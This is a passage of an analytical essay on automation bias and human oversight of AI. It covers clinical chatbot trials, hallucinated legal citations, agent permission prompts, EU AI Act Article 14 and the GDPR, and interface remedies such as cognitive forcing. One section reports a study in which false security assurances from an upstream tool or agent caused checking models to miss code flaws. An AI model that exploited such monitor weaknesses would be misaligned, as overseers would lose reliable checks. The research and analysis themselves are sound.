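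Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages cover all six patients. If the errors did no harm to the three diagnoses with sound advice, the loss on the other three averaged about 28 points. Good recommendations presumably helped some doctors, so part of the gap is help that the group given errors didn't get. Because the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, it can't show whether doctors with a chatbot that is wrong half the time do worse than doctors without one. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with such a chatbot would have done better than people without one.

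An earlier trial found that doctors gained little from a good chatbot. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use a chatbot with doctors who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors took part, and the median scores were 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

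The two trials seem to conflict, since doctors followed bad advice in one and made little use of good advice in the other. This may be partly because the Pakistani doctors received finished recommendations, much like Spatola's direct answers, whereas Goh's doctors had to decide what to ask a chatbot. In either case, a doctor who can't tell which answers are good will make mistakes, both by trusting the chatbot when it is wrong and by doubting it when it is right.

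### Invented citations

In 2023, two New York lawyers representing a client in a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the judge and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

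Damien Charlotin, who teaches in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions like this one, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell during the year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 so far and would end at about 200 at the same pace. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI. He thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

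The count leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, because a case enters the database only if a court has addressed the matter in a decision. Charlotin also has to find the decision, and he finds more of them in the United States, where court records are easier to search. However, 2,334 cases in over three years is a tiny share of the filings that courts handle worldwide.

An invented citation is a good test of whether people check a chatbot's work, because checking it is easy. A lawyer who types the case name into a legal database will find out within a minute that the case doesn't exist. Skipping this check is weak automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense. It is less clear that the term fits people without lawyers, who account for most of the cases according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). They may not know that a chatbot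 can invent a judgment, or where to look one up, although free tools for this exist, some of them from Hicks's own organisation, the Free Law Project.

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which the defendant's lawyer found cases through an internet search and put his brief through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. When the court asked him to explain, his reply contained another false citation, and a further brief he submitted while the matter was pending contained one more. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a trial, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in costs. She did not object to lawyers using AI for research, only to his refusal to verify what it produced.

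Scientists have the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated at least 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Invented references are a small share of the total, but each one got past at least one author who could have checked it.

Newer models have nearly stopped inventing references, according to an analysis in *Nature* summarised in UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, warned that invented references in papers had still increased since 2023, probably because more people use AI and many use older models. As obvious errors disappear, people will also have fewer chances to learn that they should check AI's work. Hicks says AI also makes legal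 arguments that subtly hurt the client, and a database lookup won't catch those.

### The notice that the system "can make mistakes"

Chatbot developers commonly display a notice that the system can make mistakes, often with advice to check important information. In doing so, they presume that users are responsible for finding out whether the chatbot's answers are true.

Users can check some answers but not others. They can look up a court case, open a link or add the price of a bat to the price of a ball. The tenant with the deposit can check only by learning some law or paying someone who knows it. Nobody can check everything, and a notice that is identical under every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to check. Following it literally would mean verifying a recipe as carefully as a drug dose.

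Such a notice probably changes little. Skitka's students knew their aid could fail, and putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no measurable difference. A half-hour class did not stop Volvo's drivers from hitting the obstacle, and a 20-hour course did not protect the Pakistani doctors from the planted errors. After a federal judge warned him about his own brief, the lawyer in the trademark case filed another false citation.

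None of these people were reading a notice under a chat box, and all of them got more than one line, so such a notice probably works less well than the comparison suggests. But a warning can work. In a 2021 experiment, Chiang and Yin found that a short text warning people that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. That text told people when to be careful, which a general notice does not.

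The notice may help the developer more than the user. It lets the developer argue that anyone who relied on a wrong answer had been warned, and it can make the user into something like Elish's moral crumple zone. How unfair that is depends on whether the user could have checked the answer. It seems entirely fair to blame a lawyer who bills for legal research and files a case he hasn't looked up, but much less fair to blame the tenant.

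### Agents that ask for permission

With an agent, the developer asks the user to judge an action before it happens. A coding agent might ask to install a package, run a command or delete a folder, then wait for the user to click "approve". In theory, this gives the user more control than the notice does, because the agent can't take the action without a click.

Users who check every request spend nearly all of that time on harmless ones. Suppose an agent makes 20 requests an hour, one in 1,000 would do damage, and a proper check takes a minute. Checking would take up a third of the user's working day, and catching one harmful request would take about 17 hours of checking. That is worth it if the request would have erased a customer database, but not if it would have put a file in the wrong folder. If the developer improved the agent until only one request in 10,000 was harmful, catching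 one would take about 170 hours.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two Wharton professors, write in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* that keeping people vigilant costs an organisation more as an AI's error rate falls. Bainbridge made the same point about training in her last irony. In the professors' example, an employer who paid staff a bonus for each harmful request they caught would have to make the bonus ten times as large to pay for the same minute of checking. An employer who requires a human to approve everything, without changing what people earn or answer for, may get only the appearance of control.

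A high approval rate alone is not evidence of automation bias. Someone who approves 999 of 1,000 requests may have read every one, if those 999 were harmless. The relevant measure is how often people approve harmful requests, which can't be calculated from a log of clicks unless someone has separately identified the harmful ones.

Bastani and Cachon suggest that organisations benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look for errors. A developer can apply the same idea to permissions by letting an agent read files freely and requiring approval only before it deletes something or sends data outside the company. Users are more likely to read each request if there are fewer of them. But the developer must sort the actions correctly, because users can't refuse an action they aren't asked about. The Swedish screening programme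 took a similar risk when it sent low-scoring mammograms to a single reader.

### Twice as much code

Programmers also approve AI's finished work by reviewing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer doubles, and the share that the firm later reverts, or undoes, stays the same. The firm might conclude that its reviewers are keeping up.

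If reviewers had started approving more bad code, one would expect more reverts, but not every fault leads to a revert. Developers tend to revert a change when it causes trouble quickly and is easy to remove. They fix many other faults with a further change, which would count as extra output. Once other code depends on a faulty change, undoing it may be more trouble than repairing it. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that works but is hard to understand may never be reverted, though it will slow down whoever has to change it next.

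The firm's order to double the number of pull requests also makes the share reverted harder to interpret, because developers can comply by splitting one large change into two small ones. Small changes are usually safer, so splitting could hold down the share reverted even if the code got somewhat worse. And if the share stays the same while the number of changes doubles, users meet twice as many failures even though reviewers are no less accurate. For example, a team might go from reverting 3 changes out of 100 to reverting 6 out of 200.

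Even so, a steady share would count against the simple fear that people will approve anything once AI writes more than they can read. A collapse in quality would cause crashes and failed tests, which lead developers to revert changes. There could still be slower, less visible harm. Measuring it would require counting the bugs and security flaws that people trace to each change over a year or two.

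### When one model checks another's work

When people don't have enough attention to check a system's work, they can have AI check it, as the trademark lawyer tried to do with his three rounds of AI review. This works only if the checking model detects the first system's errors, and a study from October 2026 suggests that whether it does depends on what the first system reports.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had language models look for security flaws in code using notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The code came from 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each made up of a function with a known flaw and the fixed version. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The models were also given the code, so they could have tested every note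 against it. Liu and Gao ran 16,572 of these audits on eleven model configurations from four vendors.

True notes raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Compared with true notes about the same lines of code, false assurances lowered detection of flaws by 11 points in one model and by 13 to 19 points in four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

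This resembles Skitka's experiment, where warnings reduced students' commission errors but not their omission errors. An alarm shows people where to check, but they have no reason to check anywhere when they are assured that all is well. The study doesn't establish that models and people err for the same reasons, but anyone designing a checking system has to deal with the same pattern in both.

Liu and Gao tried to reduce the problem by changing the models' instructions. The best version, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, did well at first but failed on new examples, so a written warning seems no more dependable for a model than for a person. A better method was to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step, and then show it which notes had turned out to be false. With false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points on 300 new pairs,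 without lowering accuracy when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance.

The models judged short functions in isolation, and Liu and Gao invented the false notes, so the losses in a real project could be smaller or larger. The same kind of risk arises when one agent writes code and passes it to another with a note that it has handled all the security checks. A company can have the second agent review the code before it sees the note, which takes more computing time but none of the user's attention.

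## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the officials who review automated scores

From late 2027, Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, will require that people be able to effectively oversee AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit. It also names automation bias as a tendency that the people overseeing these systems should stay aware of in themselves.

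Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing, migration control or access to public services.

### What Article 14 requires

If a city buys software that scores applications for housing benefit, the software company is the provider under the Act and the city is the deployer. The caseworker who decides each application with the score on the screen is the overseer.

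*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, places most of the obligations on the provider. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A caseworker with too many files confirming every score without reading it is arguably misuse that any provider could foresee.

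Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build measures into the software, such as a screen that shows the income figures behind each score. It can also specify measures for the deployer, such as a limit on the number of cases per day.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

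| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example from the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the software handles irregular incomes badly, and notice if refusals suddenly double |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a clear score makes it tempting to skip the file |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 70 is a probability or a ranking |
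| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Grant the benefit despite a low score |
| (e) | Intervene or stop the system safely | Suspend scoring when the income data fail to load |

The provider must make all this possible, but Article 14 does not require the caseworker to open a file. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the deployer's duties, the city must choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them.

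Paragraph 5 adds a check for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms one false match in five, both would wrongly confirm one in 25 if their mistakes were unrelated. The actual rate will be higher, because they are looking at the same two similar faces and will often make the same mistake. Separate confirmation also matters because someone who can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match may check it less carefully. Skitka's pairs of students, who shared a screen, made as many errors as students working alone.

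The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the second check where a mistake does the most harm.

### When the duties apply

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and a year later to products. Shortly before the first date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

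The official reasons for the delay were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up authorities to supervise the rules. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) came out, only a few of them had notified the European Commission of their contact point for the Act.

A system already on the market or in use on the starting date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A bank that installs scoring software in November 2027 and never redesigns it might therefore never have to comply with Article 14, while the city's housing office could wait until 2030.

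The Omnibus also weakened a related duty that has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to help staff develop that knowledge, and need not guarantee any particular level. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), advises businesses that this reduces their risk if an individual employee falls short.

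### A duty to make people aware of a bias

Article 14 appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, searched the drafting history for the reason and found little. A European Parliament opinion had referred to experiments and warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final Act contains no such explanation. The Act also does not mention algorithm aversion or any other cognitive bias.

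Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of two. Point (b) binds the provider, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office and depends partly on things only the deployer controls, such as workload, training and what managers hold staff accountable for. A software company can redesign the screen and put a warning in the manual, but it can't reduce the number of files a caseworker handles. They argue that the deployer's duty to provide competent, trained overseers should also include making them aware of automation bias. This reading is plausible, though a deployer could reply that Article 26 doesn't mention the bias.

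Laux and Ruschemeier also expect some providers to treat the duty as just sending a notice. The experiments with Skitka's students and Volvo's drivers suggest that a notice alone would achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think the effective oversight that Article 14 explicitly requires should mean measures that make the bias less likely.

Such measures can go too far if a provider that wants to look compliant encourages overseers to correct the software too often, for example by displaying doubts about its results. The deployer would pay for the unnecessary corrections, and some applicants would lose benefits that the software had correctly awarded them. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that Article 14's naming only automation bias may reflect a preference for human error over a transfer of power to machines. People wrongly refused housing benefit may not share that preference.

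### Proving what an overseer was aware of

A regulator enforcing point (b) would have to establish an overseer's state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier think automation bias itself could be evidence that the provider or deployer had failed in its duty. But a single wrong decision is rarely enough to prove bias, because a caseworker who accepts a wrong score might have made the same mistake without any software. Proving bias takes a pattern across many decisions or an experiment, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider experiments after the fact too slow and expensive for most cases.

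They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers had been told and check the time stamps on their decisions. If a caseworker confirmed a refusal four seconds after opening a 12-page file, the time stamp would be strong evidence that the caseworker had not read it. A four-minute gap would establish much less, because people can open the right pages without taking them in.

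The experts would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of software that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider considers the selection fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If ten men and ten women apply and the software picks four men and three women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the test. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on thresholds. If an overseer lets the list stand, no one could tell from the record whether the overseer deferred to the software or considered the list and judged it fair.

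*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly concludes that it is still hard to define when an overseer recognises automation bias or when oversight is effective. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards still being drafted should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Ideally, each organisation would test its own overseers, but they doubt that legislators would require anything so costly. Referring to research is cheaper and stays current as new work appears, but it leaves companies to interpret studies whose findings often conflict.

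### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

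The word "solely" lets organisations try to avoid the rule by having a clerk confirm each result and claiming that a person decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the exact factors and their weights as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that this would leave a gap, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the lender's decision and the lender could not explain how the score was calculated.

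The EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The court also saw a risk that companies would get round Article 22 of the GDPR if the score counted only as preparation for the lender's decision.

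Under the ruling, agencies can still produce credit scores if one of the exceptions applies, but people in OQ's position can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind them, a right the subpostmasters could have used against Horizon.

The court considered what lenders did with the score, not just who formally made the decision. By that standard, an insurer whose clerk confirms forty claims without opening a file may well be making automated decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could have trained overseers who know about automation bias, comply fully with Article 14, and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

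It is unclear how much influence counts as "strongly". Two lenders could each follow 97% of low scores, one because its staff read every file and usually agree, the other because its staff read nothing. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from the outside that a person really made a decision. The law may also change, because proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case.

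### What an overseer needs in practice

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes four conditions for oversight from a 2024 article by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and "fitting intentions", which means a commitment to reducing risks for the people affected.

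The EDPS addresses employers as well as overseers, because a caseworker can have an override button and still not be free to use it. It advises employers to allow enough time for review and to make sure that staff need not fear consequences for overriding the system. Where staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is in effect deciding alone and oversee it accordingly. This is practical advice rather than legal interpretation, but it fits the SCHUFA ruling well.

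Spatola calls review that lacks these conditions "procedural theater". He recommends that agencies test whether their staff can still detect a system's failures after long exposure to it, which would measure what Article 14 is supposed to achieve.

Some of the EDPS's own examples are less convincing. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced software that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed the ratings, which observers said "guided decisions" about whom to charge. But the software was meant to guide decisions, so following a rating would be evidence of bias only if officers had good reason to think it was wrong.

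### Job-centre clerks in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, based on data such as their age, education and work history. The category determined how much help they got. Clerks could change it, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100.

The clerks may have agreed with most of the results. But with only three broad categories, one would expect a conversation with the jobseeker to change a clerk's mind more often than that.

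According to the EDPS, the clerks had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and the software presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A clerk who obeys such a ban may disagree with the software every day, so awareness of automation bias, which point (b) of Article 14 is meant to provide, would not help that clerk. The power to override in point (d) would help, as would the deployer's duty to give overseers authority.

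The official rate may also understate how often clerks resisted the software. A clerk who thought it was wrong could have found it easier to enter a different answer about the jobseeker than to override the result, and the records would then show agreement.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials may not defer to algorithms more than to human experts. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. Participants received equivalent predictions from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that called the prediction into question. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defined automation bias as following the algorithm more than the expert, and they found no evidence of it in any of the experiments.

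The experiments use a narrower measure than the usual definition of automation bias. If people follow doubtful advice from an algorithm and from a human expert equally often, the comparison shows no difference, even though they may be disregarding contrary information both times. The experiments are good evidence that people don't defer to machines more than to experts, but they don't show that officials check what they are told.

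In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show it. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but civil servants may also differ from the other participants in other ways, and an effect found in only one of two experiments needs further testing.

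If selective adherence is real, the number of overrides is a poor measure of the quality of oversight. A caseworker might override a third of all low scores but almost never override one for an immigrant. An auditor counting overrides would conclude that the caseworker was using independent judgment, even though the caseworker was adding discrimination that the software may not have had.

### Judges who depart from the score

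Judges in the United States have often overridden risk scores. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and made release without money bail the default for those with low or moderate scores. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges frequently departed from this default. Releases rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

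*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. The study examined real decisions about people's liberty, and its findings are consistent with those of the second Dutch experiment. It can't rule out that judges saw relevant differences between defendants that the records did not capture.

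Judges have more reason to resist a score than job-centre clerks do. They have decided such cases for years without one, and no manager can forbid them to disagree with it. Kentucky's judges also have to win elections. If a judge follows the software and releases a defendant who then commits a serious crime, voters may hear about it, but they will probably never hear about a defendant who stayed in jail and would have been harmless.

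High status alone doesn't make people independent of automated scores. According to the EDPS, judges in the Basque Country reportedly lacked training in a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner, and they sometimes followed its results uncritically.

### Reviewers of discriminatory advice

Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested something close to what Article 14 expects of overseers. Their experiments, which the EDPS summarises, involved 1,400 professionals and covered hiring and lending decisions. Some participants received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, some from an AI without that design, and others received none. Participants did not tend to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had spelled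 those interests out.

An overseer who is supposed to protect fundamental rights ought to reject more of the unfair advice, but that advice may have been hard to recognise. A recommendation to turn down one woman can look ordinary, and the discrimination becomes visible only when somebody compares hundreds of recommendations. Reviewers who see one file at a time cannot easily make that comparison, however aware they are of their own biases. A lender would also need someone to examine the totals.

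The problem of company interests is harder to fix with better information. The finding suggests that the "fitting intentions" in the EDPS's conditions depend largely on the overseer's employer.

### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Ben Green thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. He also thinks the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt software it would otherwise have rejected as too inaccurate or unfair, because a reviewer will supposedly catch the mistakes. When someone is harmed, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

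Some evidence suggests that human oversight can create a false sense of security. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a growing number of studies in which people feel more comfortable with AI if a human is involved, but reports limited evidence that the human reduces errors. It gives the example of two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI to plan treatments, where only one has doctors review the plans. Patients may trust that hospital more even if its doctors never improve a plan.

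The EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

As written, the AI Act is less open to Green's criticism than a rule that relies on human review alone. Providers of high-risk systems must also meet other requirements, such as accuracy and data quality, and Article 14 particularly addresses the risks that remain after those are met. His criticism applies much better to Article 6(3), which lets providers decide that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk. One of the grounds is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can turn a supporting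 role into a decisive one, and that no authority checks the provider's assessment in advance. The prospect of human review can thus help a provider avoid the high-risk requirements, including human oversight.

Green would make what he calls institutional oversight the main safeguard, in place of individual reviewers. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that any reviewers could do their job. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process. For the housing office, this would mean testing caseworkers with the software before adopting it, which seems well worth the effort. Advance approval can also fail, as it did when Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt on the basis of a misleading proposal.

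### What a reviewer can still do

A reviewer who is poor at spotting the software's errors can still be useful to people who appeal. Suppose the software decides 1,000 benefit applications and gets 100 wrong, 30 of them because its data lacked a fact, such as a job that the applicant lost last week. A caseworker who judges all 1,000 applications afresh might correct 40 errors and introduce 50 new ones. A caseworker who steps in only when an applicant brings new evidence, such as a dismissal letter, could correct up to 30 errors and introduce hardly any, without being a better judge than the software. Experiments in which the person and the software see the same data can't measure this benefit.

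Reviewers can also give reasons for a decision and answer for it, which matters to people even when the review doesn't change the decision. The In-Mind article criticises Article 14 for focusing almost entirely on reducing risk and overlooking purposes like these. But it adds that explanation and accountability can be faked just as easily. A doctor who can neither explain the AI's diagnosis nor change it provides no more accountability than the AI alone, though the patient may believe otherwise.

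Appeals help only the people who make them. The deployer's duty to tell people about the system should prompt more appeals, but many people will not know that their score is wrong, or will be too ill or frightened to appeal. Even some people with Horizon convictions did not answer official letters about their convictions. If half of the 30 applicants with missing facts appeal, at least 85 of the 100 errors will remain, and the city can reduce those only by improving the software or by not using it for the cases it gets wrong.

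## Changes to interfaces and workflows that have been tested against over-reliance

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors corrects six and leaves 14. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 1% of the 980 correct decisions, that adds about ten new errors, for a total of about 24, compared with 20 if no one had reviewed the decisions.

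Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

The left side is the share of all decisions that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that the reviewer changes from right to wrong. In the example, these are 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 and 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098. To reduce errors overall, this reviewer would have to catch more than 49% of the errors or overturn fewer correct decisions.

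| Per 1,000 decisions | System's errors | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 6 | 9.8 | 23.8 |
| Better reviewer, who catches 60% | 20 | 12 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Worse system, original reviewer | 100 | 30 | 9 | 79 |
| Better system, original reviewer | 5 | 1.5 | 10 | 13.5 |

The original reviewer helps only if the system is wrong more than about 3.2% of the time, so they can start to do harm if the software improves and they don't.

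Both sides of the condition count overrides, so it means that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. An organisation can test this without knowing the system's error rate by asking an expert to re-examine the decisions that reviewers changed.

The calculation assumes yes-or-no decisions. With more options, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another. The calculation also weights all errors equally, although a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary recall. Even the original reviewer is worth having if each error caught prevents more than about 1.6 times the harm that a wrongful override causes.

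In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise judge oversight by how much it reduces harm, and warn that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases. The most demanding goal they describe is for the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone.

Most remedies for over-reliance are meant to help people catch a larger share of errors. They may also lead people to reject more good advice, so a useful test has to measure both. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. They classed the effect of the interventions as positive in seven studies, negative in five and not explicit in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies.

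### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they accept advice. Medicine and aviation used such steps before AI tools did, for example by requiring doctors to consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs online with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In the first forcing design, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds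 for it.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people still followed almost half of the AI's wrong suggestions. People without AI did much better on the same meals.

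Forcing also barely changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 percentage points on those should have raised the total by almost five points. It rose by only one, which suggests that people did worse when the AI was right because they rejected more of its good advice. The averages imply that they picked the right ingredient for about 67% of the meals the AI got right with forcing and 72% without it, though these figures are rough because Buçinca and colleagues adjusted their averages statistically.

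The effects of the three forcing steps did not differ significantly, but the steps take very different amounts of time. Over 1,000 decisions, a 30-second wait adds more than eight hours, while clicking a button adds a few minutes.

Users found the system more complex when it used cognitive forcing. Those who liked and trusted the AI more did worse on the meals it got wrong, so an employer who picks the interface staff prefer may choose badly.

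Forcing seemed to help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a similar pattern in an experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among its 373 participants, particularly those who enjoy thinking less. If that pattern is general, forcing helps least the people who are most likely to need it.

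It is also harder to apply to long pieces of work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks. They had put errors into three of the five. Before the final review, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

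The abstract says that the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". The group that answered them accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but it differed significantly only from the "what if" group, which accepted the most. Neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions. The "what if" questions may have made people worse at spotting errors, yet participants rated them as more helpful.

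Ghosh and colleagues report a second analysis, adjusted for differences between participants, that exactly reverses the ranking for accuracy. It also reverses the effect of the tasks, so the researchers may simply have coded right and wrong answers the other way round. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence for either kind of question.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that cognitive forcing still centers on the machine's recommendation. The interface may hide the recommendation at first, but the information it provides explains only the machine's choice. Miller proposes support that starts from the person's own hypotheses. A doctor torn between two diagnoses would see evidence about both, not just the reasons for the one the software recommends.

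### Explanations and the cost of checking

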